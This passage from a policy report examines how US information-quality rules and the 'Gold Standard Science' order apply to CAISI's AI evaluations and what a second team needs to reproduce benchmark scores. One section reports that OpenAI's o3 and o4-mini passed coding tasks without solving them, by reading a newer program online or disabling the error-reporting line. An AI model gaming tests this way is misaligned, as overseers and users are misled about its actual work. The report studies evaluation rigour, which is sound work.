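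OMB said agencies should tolerate less imprecision when the information is more important, but it did not set a numerical limit. CAISI's margin of ±28 points on DeepSeek's score would be too wide for checking a recomputation, because it describes how uncertain the model's ability is, given the tests CAISI ran. A second analyst with the same records and fitting method should get almost exactly CAISI's score of 800. A result of 775 would be within the margin, but it would probably mean that either CAISI or the analyst had made a mistake, or that they had made different choices.

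OMB valued transparency more for showing the public how much a result depends on the agency's choices than for catching errors. With CAISI's records, an outsider could give every benchmark equal weight, or remove ARC-AGI-2, and see whether DeepSeek's lag was still eight months.

### When the data cannot be public

The guidelines do not override privacy, trade secrets, intellectual property or other reasons for confidentiality. When an agency withholds data or methods for such a reason, it must apply "especially rigorous robustness checks" and document them. A robustness check repeats a calculation with a different reasonable choice to see whether the conclusion changes. CAISI could refit its model without PortBench, its private software benchmark, or use another fitting method, and publish the lag each time. Each agency decides which checks suit its work, so it could choose ones that are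 easy to pass, but readers would know which it had chosen.

In every case, the agency must identify the specific data sources, quantitative methods and assumptions it used. CAISI could withhold the PortBench tasks, but it would still have to explain how it fitted PortBench's partial scores into a formula for successes and failures.

In April 2019, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) memorandum M-19-15, *Improving Implementation of the Information Quality Act*, encouraged "tiered access", in which an agency offers several versions of a dataset with different levels of detail. OMB was mainly thinking of personal data, but the idea suits benchmarks too. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could publish each model's result on each numbered task without publishing the tasks themselves. OMB also suggested letting a qualified outsider reanalyse the data under the same confidentiality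 rules as the original analysts. Its example was a reanalysis, published in 2000, of two studies of air pollution and mortality.

### Risks to health and safety

Agencies that analyse risks to human health, safety or the environment must also adopt or adapt a standard from the 1996 amendments to the Safe Drinking Water Act. Under the first part of that standard, an agency should use the best available peer-reviewed science, and data collected by accepted methods or the best available methods.

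The second part concerns how an agency presents a risk to the public. In a document supporting a regulation, it should give the following as far as practicable:

- each population that the estimate covers
- the expected risk, or a central estimate of it
- appropriate upper and lower bounds
- each significant uncertainty, and the studies that would help resolve it
- peer-reviewed studies for and against the estimate, and how the agency reconciled them

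It is unclear how much of CAISI's work this covers. A ranking of models by hacking ability measures what they can do, not how likely anyone is to suffer harm. A finding that a model helps novices make a biological weapon is much closer to an analysis of a risk to health. NIST's guidelines include no version of the drinking-water standard, so CAISI's staff cannot use them to decide which work is covered.

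OMB allowed agencies to waive quality standards temporarily in urgent situations, such as an imminent threat to homeland security. But the waiver depends on how much latitude an agency's own guidelines give, and NIST's guidelines do not mention a waiver.

### Which information is influential

Under OMB's 2002 definition, information is influential if it clearly and substantially affects important policies or business decisions, or if an agency can reasonably expect it to. Many agencies copied this definition into their own guidelines, so in 2019 OMB asked them to list the specific types of influential information they produce.

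M-19-15 also set a stricter test for policy decisions. Information is influential when it is a "principal basis" for a federal decision, meaning that without it, officials would find the same decision hard to reach or the decision would lose its scientific, financial or statistical foundation. Supporting an important decision is not enough. If the Commerce Department would have restricted a Chinese model anyway for diplomatic reasons, a CAISI report it cited in support would not be influential under this test.

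The memorandum also made the duties for influential information more specific. Agencies should release the computer code behind an analysis if law and policy allow. When results come from a statistical model or machine learning, reproducibility requires at least the specific methods, equations or algorithms, parameters and assumptions. CAISI published the equation for its V4 Pro scores, but not the fitted task difficulties, which are parameters. An agency that relies on outside data must also describe those data well enough for the public to reproduce its conclusions. That would be difficult for ARC-AGI-2 because its tasks are private.

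The Office of Management and Budget left agencies considerable freedom and emphasized this in *Improving Implementation of the Information Quality Act* (2023), a set of answers to common questions. It wrote that no single form of disclosure suits every kind of influential information, and that agencies could release a limited version of confidential data, for example with some variables redacted.

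NIST has used its freedom to exempt itself almost entirely. In its 2019 response to M-19-15, NIST said it believed it produced no influential scientific information. It still takes that position in its guidelines, which it last updated on 8 July 2026, two months after the V4 Pro evaluation. Its stated reason is that it is a non-regulatory agency.

This reason is weak, because OMB's own examples of influential information include gross domestic product (GDP) and the unemployment rate. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which like NIST is part of the Commerce Department, calculates GDP to guide other people's decisions, not to regulate anyone. NIST also overlooks the effects of information on private companies, which can be large even if the publisher has no regulatory powers. Its position made more sense when its best-known products were reference data and measurement standards than it does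 now that cabinet members quote its rankings of AI companies.

NIST's guidelines allow a different answer. Under them, program managers should treat a product as influential if it represents NIST's official view and meets the principal-basis test. But one definition requires an impact on public policy "and" private decisions, while another requires an impact on either. Under the first, a report that changed what thousands of companies bought would not be influential unless it also changed policy.

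### The "Gold Standard Science" order

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14303, which the government published as the Federal Register's *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (2025). It defines Gold Standard Science by nine tenets:

1. reproducible
2. transparent
3. open about error and uncertainty
4. collaborative and interdisciplinary
5. sceptical of its own findings and assumptions
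6. designed so that evidence could disprove its hypotheses
7. subject to unbiased peer review
8. willing to accept negative results as useful
9. free of conflicts of interest

CAISI's mandate includes both comparing American models with Chinese ones and helping to secure American dominance of international standards. This may conflict with the last tenet, but the order does not define a conflict of interest, so it is unclear whether an agency's mission can count as one.

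The order requires more disclosure than the 2002 guidelines. Agency heads must publish the data, analyses and conclusions associated with influential scientific information, along with the models that generated it and, where applicable, their source code. For the V4 Pro evaluation, this would mean publishing the grid of task results and the program that fitted the ability scores. Agencies often withhold internal deliberations under exemption 5 of the Freedom of Information Act, but employees may not use that exemption to withhold these models unless the agency head notifies the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and then gives written permission.

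These duties apply only as far as practicable and must be consistent with laws and policies that protect national security, personal data and confidential business information. The agency also decides for itself whether its information is influential. NIST's view is that it produces none, so the duty to publish would not apply to it.

Other parts of the order apply even if the information is not influential. Employees who communicate scientific information must stay consistent with the underlying analysis and should communicate the degree of uncertainty. If the information comes from a model, they should mention its material assumptions. The order covers these employees whatever their job and makes no exception for press releases. An exaggerated announcement could therefore violate the order even though the Information Quality Act guidelines exclude it.

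Political appointees control enforcement. Each agency head must choose a "senior appointee" to run the process for evaluating alleged violations, correcting scientific information and referring employees for possible discipline. The appointee may consult scientists but does not have to. Unless another law requires otherwise, this internal process is the only way to pursue a violation, and the order creates no right enforceable in court.

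A separate provision could exempt much of CAISI's work. The agency head decides how far the order applies to actions that pertain to national security, homeland security, or foreign or military affairs. CAISI describes its agreements with developers as covering national security testing, so the Commerce Secretary could plausibly decide that the order does not apply to the results.

### How the Commerce Department carried it out

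The Department of Commerce's *Gold Standard Science Implementation Plan* (2025), which Lutnick sent to OSTP that August, lists NIST among four bureaus whose main mission is to generate scientific information. It describes scientific benchmarks for trustworthy AI as part of NIST's work. The department would therefore find it hard to argue that AI evaluation is not science, even though NIST's definition of scientific information does not mention computer science. The *GSS Policy Brief* (2025) from SPARC, a coalition that promotes open research, reported that NIST was adding all nine tenets to its scientific integrity programme.

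In a review for the American Institute of Physics, Daniel (2025) found that the agencies' first plans largely continued or expanded existing policies, despite the order's language of reform. Agencies must also report to OSTP by 1 September each year, starting in 2026, according to ExecutiveGov.

The Department of Commerce issued more detailed rules a year later. Its *Updates* list a new order on Gold Standard Science and a revised order on scientific integrity, both effective on 19 August 2026. The revised order, *Scientific Integrity* (2026), expressly covers political appointees who handle scientific information. It requires the department to correct errors, including honest ones, and to notify the appropriate audiences.

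A scientific integrity officer, who reports to the Deputy Secretary, decides whether to investigate an allegation. If so, the officer appoints a panel of five department employees, including three experts in the subject. Allegations against people who work directly under the Secretary or Deputy Secretary go to the department's inspector general. The panel gives scientists a larger role than the president's order requires, but the department uses it only for units without their own procedure. NIST has a scientific integrity programme, so complaints about CAISI may be investigated by NIST rather than by a department panel.

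### Supporters and critics

The order's supporters think it addresses a weakness in research. *Restoring Gold Standard Science executive order directly confronts the reproducibility crisis*, from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, quotes the institute's Marlo Lewis calling the order a "sea-change in national policy". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump is Restoring Gold Standard Science in America* (2025) presents the order as a way to rebuild public trust.

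The order cites a federal fisheries agency that relied on a worst-case projection of the North Atlantic right whale population, even though the agency believed the projection was very likely wrong. A federal appeals court overturned the agency's resulting opinion. The case is a good argument for making agencies explain their assumptions, including those behind AI rankings. According to MeriTalk, OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, made the broader claim that diversity, equity and inclusion efforts threatened diversity of thought in science. That claim has little bearing on whether outsiders can check a benchmark score.

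FABBS's *Executive Order ‘Restoring Gold Standard Science’* (2025), from a federation of behavioural and brain science associations, disputed the order's account of public opinion, citing Pew research in which trust in science was lower than before the pandemic but had recently risen. More seriously, PEER, a group that supports public employees in environmental work, warned that the appointees who enforce the rules need no scientific expertise and that nobody can appeal their decisions.

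The president's order puts the appointees in charge only of alleged violations, and the Information Quality Act still lets people who request a correction appeal. PEER therefore overstated the appointees' power when it said that they would make all decisions about evaluating scientific information. But it was right that an official with no scientific training could decide whether a finding met the nine tenets.

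That power could discourage inconvenient findings as well as bad ones, because every AI evaluation has some uncertainty that an appointee could call inadequately explained. Gehrke and Pacenza (2026) argued in *A Year in, the Trump Administration is Exercising “Gold Standard” Suppression* that agencies had already used the order to justify removing scientific information from public access. The risk is greater for CAISI if, as former officials told the Associated Press, its leaders now report informally to a White House office. Clearer rules on when an appointee may withdraw a finding, and a requirement to publish the reasons each time, would reduce the risk without weakening the disclosure duties.

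### The DeepSeek V4 Pro report

CAISI published this evaluation in its own name on a government website, so the basic quality standard should apply. NIST's guidelines exclude "findings" and "reports" that employees publish, which could cover almost everything CAISI writes. But OMB meant this exclusion for government scientists who publish research as academics do, not for information that an agency presents as its official position. NIST therefore had to review the report before publication, and people affected by it can ask for a correction.

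It is harder to say whether the report is influential. No federal decision is publicly known to have depended on it, so it does not seem to meet the principal-basis test. It could still meet the broader 2002 definition if many companies rejected DeepSeek because of it. NIST could not rule this out without finding out how buyers use the report.

If the report is influential, CAISI has disclosed too little. It would have to name its fitting method and all 16 benchmarks, publish the task results and code as far as the exceptions allow, and document robustness checks for anything it withholds.

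Even if the report does not count as influential, the executive order's rule on communicating uncertainty applies unless the Commerce Secretary treats the work as a national security matter. The report's most important omission under that rule is a range for the eight-month lag, because officials are more likely to repeat that figure than any other. NIST's own policy also requires measurement results to include a quantitative statement of uncertainty. The policy covers "most" NIST measurements, and its listed examples do not include AI evaluations.

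### A short preliminary assessment

The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 was preliminary, and its estimate of the model's overall hacking ability came from a single benchmark, but neither fact exempts it from the guidelines. The guidelines do not exclude preliminary findings, although they let agencies match the level of review to the nature and timeliness of the information.

A short assessment can be influential if it is the only evidence available when officials must decide. Khanna relied on this assessment in his letter to Lutnick, but a legislator's request for action is not a federal decision. The assessment would become influential if the Commerce Department restricted Chinese open-weight models mainly because of it.

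The duties can therefore arise long after publication. In OMB's example, an agency issues a regulation that relies on studies that were not influential when they first appeared. Before proposing the regulation, the agency must check whether the studies meet the reproducibility standard. If they do not, it may rely on them only if it meets the standards for transparency and robustness checks. An agency that wanted to regulate on the basis of the Kimi K3 assessment would need records that CAISI may not have prepared for publication.

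Some of those records may be in Britain. The Information Quality Act does not bind UK AISI, but the guidelines cover outside findings that an American agency publishes as if it agrees with them. The executive order's disclosure duty covers only information the agency has. CAISI could therefore be responsible for the accuracy of a British result without having the transcripts that an outsider would need to check it.

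### A result that only the developer sees

If CAISI tests an unreleased model and sends the results only to the developer, it has not disseminated them. NIST expressly excludes from dissemination calibration reports and other reports it releases to a single customer. It says its commitment to quality extends to such work, but the developer has no right to request a correction under the Information Quality Act.

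The executive order defines influential information more broadly, to include whatever an agency produces or uses as well as what it disseminates. A private warning that leads a company to delay a major model could have a clear and substantial effect on an important private decision. CAISI would then have to publish the data behind the warning, although the exceptions for confidential business information and national security would probably let it withhold most of the data.

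If a developer describes CAISI's findings in the documents it publishes with a new model, the basic quality standard would apply to those findings only if CAISI sponsors the publication. Under OMB's guidelines, an agency sponsors a publication if it tells someone else to release the information or has authority to approve it first. The standard would not apply if the developer alone decides what to write.

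The government might also use a private result against the developer, for example in an export-control order that names one company. The exclusion for adjudicative processes might then apply. OMB excluded these processes because the people in them already have established ways to contest a decision, so the developer would have to use those to challenge the test.

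## What a second team needs to repeat an evaluation

The test in the White House guidelines is whether an outsider could reproduce an agency's results from the same data. This is only one way to repeat an evaluation, and other ways reveal different mistakes.

### Three kinds of repetition

In a recomputation, a second team recalculates the reported figures from the original records of the test runs. The team needs the result of every task in every run and the code that turned those results into a score. Recomputation can expose an arithmetic error, a questionable weighting or tasks that the evaluator left out without saying so. It can't show that the model scored well by luck, because it uses the same runs.

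In a re-run, the second team runs the same tests on the same model with the same settings. A different score may mean that chance affected one of the results, or that the first team used a setting it never wrote down. A re-run won't catch faulty checks like those that put the weaker model first in the earlier example.

An independent test checks the same conclusion with different tasks or methods. In July 2026, CAISI judged GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open-weight model, to be about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 also came closest to Opus 4.6 on UK AISI's own set of 70 narrow hacking tasks, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). The conclusion therefore doesn't rest on one list of tasks. It may still depend on the kind of task, because GLM-5.2 got only as far as the older Opus 4.5 in UK AISI's simulated attack on a company network. The two institutes also work together and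 share software, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected teams.

When independent tests by two teams disagree, nobody can tell whether the tasks or the settings caused the difference unless both teams kept good enough records for someone to re-run the tests.

### The model and how it is served

A model's public name doesn't identify it precisely enough for a second team to repeat an evaluation. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports tests of two checkpoints (saved states of a model's parameters) of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The newer checkpoint did better and was the first model to complete both of the institute's network simulations. An evaluator should therefore disclose the exact checkpoint or version identifier and the dates of the test.

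Even an exact identifier is little use if a second team can't get the model. While Mythos and Fable were withdrawn in 2026, no outsider could have re-run a test on either. If the evaluator has kept the transcripts, a second team can at least recompute the scores. Open-weight models are easier to preserve. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* noted that Moonshot AI released the weights of its Kimi K3 model after the British and American institutes had assessed it. Other teams can now run the model themselves.

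A second team would still have to choose a numerical format. Quantization stores a model's parameters with fewer bits, which saves memory but can make the model less accurate. CAISI tested a compressed version of GLM-5.2 with eight bits per parameter instead of 16. Companies that host the same model may also set different limits on how much text it can handle, or run faulty software. *Best Practice* (2026), written for the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, warns that such problems are hard to detect from total scores. The evaluator should name the numerical format and the hosting company, or the hardware and software if it hosted the model itself.

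### Prompt, scaffold and budget

GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on mathematics without Z.ai's recommended prompt, which asks the model for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. With the prompt, it scored 97.8% on the SMT 2025 contest, ahead of Opus 4.8 (95.7%) and Mythos Preview (95.0%). A 5–10% drop would put it at 88–93%, behind both. CAISI did not state whether it also gave the prompt to the American models.

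Giving each model a different prompt can be fair. The international network says evaluators should always score answers the same way but may vary the prompts to see each model at its best. The danger is that they tune a prompt on the same tasks they use for the reported results. As a rule of thumb, the network suggests tuning on 70–80% of the tasks and reporting results only on the rest. For the 58 problems of SMT 2025, that would leave 12 to 17, each worth six to eight percentage points. An evaluator should disclose the final prompt for each model, the prompts it tried and rejected, and the tasks it used to choose between them.

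The scaffold can matter as much as the prompt. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested how far models could get in attacking V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. It has 41 known bugs and 16 milestones, which range from reaching the faulty code to running an attacker's own code. With a plain scaffold, GPT-5.5 built a working attack component inside the engine on 13 bugs. In Codex, OpenAI's command-line tool, it did so on 20, and the average cost of an attempt fell from $51 to $10.

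Lee and Brumley also tried a scaffold that coached models during the task, for example by reminding them to submit their work. Coaching raised GPT-5.5's count from 13 bugs to 22 but lowered Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 16 to 8, partly because more of Gemini's runs ended in technical failures. A second team therefore needs the scaffold's code, its version and any automatic reminders. The Stanford AIMS Lab treats each combination of model and scaffold as a separate test subject.

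UK AISI limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task in its narrow hacking suite. Within that limit, GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest tasks. It solved the sixth on every attempt once the institute removed the limit. Lee and Brumley capped turns at 300 instead, because a limit on money or time would penalise models with expensive or slow providers. A time limit also makes an evaluation harder to repeat, since the same model may run more slowly next month. The evaluator should publish the limit and how many attempts reached it.

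### Safeguards

For its capability tests, CAISI had the developers' filters switched off on Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 but left the models' trained refusals in place. A second team that used the public products might get lower scores because the filters blocked its requests.

An evaluator should disclose which safeguards were active and how often the model refused. But few outsiders can get a version without filters, so repeating an evaluation of a closed model may depend on the developer's permission. Rivals and academics who doubt a score usually can't test the unfiltered version, though the developer can.

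### Sampling, grading and cheating

Language models choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Answers can vary even at a temperature of zero, because the provider's servers process requests in batches. Evaluators should disclose the sampling settings, the number of attempts at each task and the rule for combining them. A model with a one-in-three chance of solving a task on each attempt will average about 33% over many attempts. If the evaluator gives it three attempts and counts the best, its chance of success is 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%.

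The average also doesn't show how predictable the model is. One model may always fail the same 30% of tasks, while another fails different tasks each time. A buyer can work around the first model's failures but not the second's. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models, argues that evaluators should run every task several times to tell such models apart.

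Small differences in grading can also change a score. In July 2026, CAISI reported the share of relevant test cases that a model's code passed on SWE-bench Verified. Code that passes nine of ten test cases scores 90% under that rule but zero under the all-or-nothing rule in the calendar example. The task list can change too, and CAISI used 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks in a 2025 study of cheating but 489 in the July report. A second team needs the task list and the grading code. If another AI model does the grading, as on the FrontierScience benchmark, the team also needs that model's name, its instructions and the grade it gave each answer.

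Some models pass tasks without solving them. In the 2025 study, CAISI gave models internet access on SWE-bench Verified so that they could install software. OpenAI's o3 passed two tasks by using that access to read a newer version of the program it was supposed to repair. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, passed five by satisfying the checks without properly fixing the fault, for instance by disabling the line of code that reported the error. Five tasks out of 498 add one percentage point to a score.

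A team that blocks the internet may get a lower score than one that allows it, even if both follow the published method. Evaluators should disclose which sites a model could reach, how they searched for cheating and how they scored the cases they found. CAISI used an AI tool to search the transcripts and had people confirm each successful case, but it acknowledged that the tool could have missed some.

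### Two scores for GLM-5.2

GLM-5.2 received two official scores on ExploitBench in July 2026. CAISI's report gives 21.4%, with a standard error of 0.9 points. The joint UK AISI and CAISI assessment, published on 23 July, gives 24%, or 24.4% on its chart, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

Chance is a possible but weak explanation for the gap of 3.0 points. If the second score had the same standard error as the first, 0.9 points, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.9² + 0.9²), or about 1.3 points. The gap is 2.4 times as large, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large only about once in 50 comparisons.

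The scoring rule is a more likely explanation, because ExploitBench has two. Lee and Brumley ran each model three times on each bug and counted every flag it captured in any of the three runs. The benchmark's public leaderboard instead uses the average share of flags captured across runs, as Epoch AI explains. For the same three runs, the first method can never give a lower score than the second.

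CAISI did not state how many runs produced its 21.4%, but the standard error it reported suggests three. If all 16 flags apply to each of the 41 bugs, a single run has 656 possible flags. No whole number of flags gives 21.4%, because 140 of 656 is 21.3% and 141 is 21.5%, so CAISI must have averaged several runs. Three runs would give 3 × 656 = 1,968 yes-or-no results and, if these are independent, a standard error of √(0.214 × 0.786 / 1,968), or 0.9 points. The same calculation gives 1.1 points for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, as in CAISI's table.

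The joint score looks more like a single count, since 160 of 656 flags is 24.4%. The institutes also published the number of bugs on which each model had reached each milestone, which would fit a best-of-three score. Z.ai's page for its next model, *GLM-5.3* (2026), lists the same 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and has a footnote describing best-of-three scoring, which covers only Z.ai's own test of GLM-5.3. The company may therefore have copied the GLM-5.2 figure from the institutes.

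CAISI therefore most likely reported an average in one document and a best-of-three score in the other. The model would need only about 20 extra flags across the 41 bugs to make up the difference. The joint score may instead have come from one run per bug. A single run has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so chance would then produce a gap this large about once in nine comparisons. These probabilities are rough because flags on the same bug tend to rise and fall together.

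Coaching is a less likely cause. CAISI used coaching for the 21.4% score, and the institutes did not say whether they used it for the other score. Coaching slightly helped GLM-5.1, the previous model, in Lee and Brumley's tests, so switching it off should have lowered the second score. A different numerical format or scaffold could also have contributed.

The discrepancy doesn't undermine the finding that Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2, provided the institutes scored both models in the same way, but it makes comparing Kimi K3's 32% with GPT-5.5's 40.7% from the earlier report risky. One sentence on the number of runs and how the institutes combined them would have shown whether those two scores are comparable.

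### One success in ten attempts

The joint assessment also tested Kimi K3 on The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulation of a company network with about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, which nobody defends. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models succeeded in six and seven.

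A 95% confidence interval contains the success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. The exact method for small samples gives these intervals:

| Successes in ten attempts | 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% to 45% |
| 6 | 26% to 88% |
| 7 | 35% to 93% |

Kimi K3's true success rate might be anywhere from near zero to almost half. Its interval overlaps those of both American models, but there could still be a real difference between them. If two models were equally good, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as one success against six about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. For one against seven, the figure is about 2%.

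The results therefore suggest that Kimi K3 is weaker but do not show by how much. Such counts can change easily. UK AISI first reported that GPT-5.5 had completed the simulation in two of ten attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and later reported three. This increase is not evidence that the model improved.

The number of steps completed is more informative than whether an attempt succeeded, because it distinguishes an attempt that failed at once from one that nearly succeeded. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the most capable American models step 28.5. The institutes gave no range for these averages, so a second team can't tell how large a difference in its own results would suggest a problem. Publishing the last step of each attempt would show the spread and take one line per model.

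The finding that Kimi K3 can complete the attack at all is much firmer, because a single success proves it. This may be the more important result for a government worried about misuse.

### The same tasks or similar tasks

Whether a second team should expect the same score depends on whether it uses the same tasks. NIST's AI 800-3, a report on the statistics of AI evaluation, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy, either of which a single percentage can represent. NIST's *New Report* (2026) explains that benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on one fixed set of questions. Generalized accuracy is its performance on the wider class of similar questions from which the benchmark might have come.

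Suppose a benchmark has n tasks, the evaluator runs each one K times, and the model solves task i with probability pᵢ. Benchmark accuracy is the average of the pᵢ. Its standard error reflects only the luck of individual runs:

√(Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / K) / n

For generalized accuracy, the choice of tasks is a matter of luck too. If s is the standard deviation of the model's average scores on the different tasks, the standard error is:

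s / √n

Suppose a model always solves 120 of 200 software repair tasks and never solves the other 80. Its benchmark accuracy is 60% with no error, and every re-run will give 60%. Its generalized accuracy is also about 60%, but with a standard error of 3.5 points, because another 200 tasks might have been easier or harder. The only way to reduce that error is to add more tasks, since re-running the same ones gives the same result.

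Another model might have a 60% chance of solving each task. A single run then has a standard error of 3.5 points for both quantities, and ten runs of each task reduce it to 1.1. The two models have the same score but need different remedies, and an outsider can't tell them apart without the results of repeated runs.

Evaluators commonly calculate only one standard error, by dividing the standard deviation of the task results by the square root of the number of tasks. NIST found that this works for generalized accuracy, which covers the wider class of similar questions, but makes the margins too wide for benchmark accuracy, which covers only the fixed questions on the test. It also found that some pairs of models differed clearly on the fixed questions of GPQA-Diamond, a science test, but not on the wider class. An evaluator could therefore correctly report that one model scored higher than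 another on the test and still have too little evidence to call it better at science.

NIST also tried generalized linear mixed models, which resemble item response theory but treat question difficulties as draws from a common distribution. On data from 22 language models and three benchmarks, this often gave narrower margins of error but required more assumptions. The most important is that the questions represent some wider class. ExploitBench's 41 bugs might represent recent bugs in V8, but no formula can make them representative of hacking in general.

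### Three reporting standards

CAISI released its own draft guidance on what evaluators should report, AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March (CAISI, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, 2026). The draft recommends that evaluators quantify uncertainty and avoid claims that go beyond the benchmark (Smith, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, 2026). It also suggests that they consider publishing the result of each task, and it lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

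Princeton researchers recommended that CAISI go further by making repeated runs a basic requirement and treating transcripts as essential for judging safety. In their own work, they had found from transcripts that AI customer service agents most often broke rules by charging or refunding the wrong amount, which the final scores did not show.

The international network's document, published in July 2026, builds on the draft and is more useful for planning a re-run. It tells evaluators to keep full logs of the model's inputs and outputs and the grader's decisions, and to record the model version, provider, settings and exact version of the code, as well as the settings they tried and discarded. But it concentrates on keeping these records rather than publishing them, and it leaves out tests of safeguards and most of the special problems of agents, which are central to CAISI's work on hacking.

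STREAM is a 2025 proposal for the reports that developers publish with new models, starting with tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Its main purpose is to help readers judge whether a test supports a claim about danger, so it covers matters that a second team could ignore when repeating the test, such as how the tasks relate to a real threat and how well people perform on them.

A second team needs the task results described in CAISI's draft to recompute an evaluation, and the settings on the network's list to re-run it. STREAM helps the team choose an independent test. All three standards are voluntary, and CAISI's May and July reports did not follow its own draft's suggestion on task results.

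Lee and Brumley showed that an evaluator can publish much more, even about hacking. They released ExploitBench's code, its test environments and all transcripts from publicly available models. They could do so partly because developers had already fixed the bugs. CAISI would have a better reason to withhold transcripts of attacks on software that is still vulnerable.

### Who built and paid for the benchmark

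On 28 October 2026 Scale AI, a company that builds AI tests for government and business, announced DualChem, a benchmark of 600 questions about chemistry that has both harmless and dangerous uses. It was the first benchmark from Scale's research agreement with CAISSI (formerly CAISI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The government chose the subject. Scale tested about 30 models, and the best answered roughly 67% correctly.

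Scale keeps the questions private, so outsiders can't inspect the test and have more reason to ask who wrote it. If some of the tested developers were Scale's customers or investors, the company might have an interest in which models did well. FedScoop described the type of agreement but not who paid for the work. Scale and CAISI should disclose the funding, any business ties to the tested developers, and who saw the questions before the tests.

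Disclosing interests helps readers decide which scores to check, though an interest doesn't make a score wrong. In its July report, CAISI credits OpenAI with developing FrontierScience and SWE-bench Verified, so readers can check whether OpenAI's model did unusually well on them. GPT-5.5 didn't, trailing Mythos Preview by four points on FrontierScience and almost nine on SWE-bench Verified. Lee and Brumley similarly disclosed that Brumley also works for the security company Bugcrowd and that they had tested Mythos Preview under an agreement with Anthropic.

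### A disclosure list for one score

The table applies these requirements to GLM-5.2's two scores on ExploitBench.

| Record | CAISI's report (21.4%) | Joint assessment (24.4%) |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical format | 8-bit | Not stated |
| Hosting | CAISI's own cloud servers, with chips named | Not stated |
| Tasks | 41 bugs | 41 bugs |
| Scaffold | CAISI's version, adjusted to match the original | Not stated |
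| Coaching | On | Not stated |
| Budget | 300 messages per task | Not stated |
| Sampling settings | Z.ai's recommendations, without the values | Not stated |
| Safeguards on GLM-5.2 | Trained refusals active, no added filters | Not stated |
| Internet access | Not stated | Not stated |
| Runs per bug | Not stated, but probably three | Not stated |
| Rule for combining runs | Not stated | Not stated |
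| Margin of error | Standard error | 95% interval on a chart |
| Results for each bug | Not published | Only totals for each milestone |
| Transcripts | Not published | Not published |
| Builder of the benchmark | Named | Named |
| Funding of the benchmark | Not stated | Not stated |
| Date and changes | 8 July on the cover, but with a figure from 17 July | 23 July, updated 12 August without a list of changes |

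CAISI's own report discloses enough for another team to attempt a re-run, though the team would have to guess some settings. The joint assessment is much harder to repeat. Most of its missing entries are only a few words long, and the evaluators must have known them when they ran the tests, even if a short text may be excusable in an assessment that the institutes called preliminary and published a week after Kimi K3's release. The transcripts need separate treatment because they might help someone attack a computer, which none of the short entries would.

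### How close is close enough

The White House guidelines set no numerical limit on imprecision. A recomputed score should match the published one to the last digit, except for differences caused by any randomness in the fitting software.

For a re-run, the tolerance should come from the luck of individual runs, because both teams use the same tasks. If the scores are A and B, with standard errors a and b, they are similar when:

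|A − B| ≤ 1.96 × √(a² + b²)

With a standard error of 0.9 points for each score, the tolerance is 2.5 points. GLM-5.2's two scores are 3.0 points apart, so they would not count as similar under this rule, and the institutes would have to explain the difference to readers. A difference larger than the tolerance should be investigated before anyone draws a conclusion from it, because even a perfect re-run falls outside the tolerance 5% of the time. Across nine independent benchmarks, the chance of this happening at least once is 37%.

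A weakness of the rule is that a careless team can pass it by running very few tests. Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts on The Last Ones. By the exact test used earlier, a second team could get anything from zero to six successes in ten without contradicting that result. One of the American models that Kimi K3 supposedly trailed also scored six.

To prevent this, a second condition should limit the tolerance to half the difference that supports the finding. GPT-5.5 led GLM-5.2 by 19 points on ExploitBench, so a tolerance of 2.5 points is small enough. On The Last Ones, the difference between one and six successes in ten is 50 points, so the tolerance should be at most 25. In the worst case, each team would need about 31 attempts per model. At up to 100 million tokens an attempt, that could take three billion tokens, so evaluators may prefer to compare the steps completed. If they can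 run only ten attempts, they can still report that a model succeeded, but they shouldn't rank it by its success rate.

An independent test uses different tasks, so its scores need not match the first team's. The second team should instead decide beforehand which result would contradict the first team's conclusion, allowing for chance variation both in which tasks are chosen and between runs of the same task. For GLM-5.2, UK AISI could have specified that the finding would fail if the model performed closer to Opus 4.5 than to Opus 4.6. The finding would then have held on the 70 narrow tasks but failed on the network simulation.

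## Checking results when the test data must stay private

An evaluator may publish a finding but withhold the tasks, the transcripts or access to the model. Most outsiders then can't recompute the score or re-run the test, but the evaluator can still let someone check the finding. Who can check it, and how much they may see, depends on why the evaluator withheld the material.

### Four reasons for withholding

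Contamination is the easiest problem to work around, because the evaluator only has to keep the tasks out of training data. A reviewer can still study every task and transcript as long as nothing ends up online, and the evaluator can publish the whole benchmark once it has a replacement. Developers have a similar worry about descriptions of their safeguards. Anthropic omitted some details of its model monitoring from a public report to keep them out of search indexes and training data, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on its security findings.

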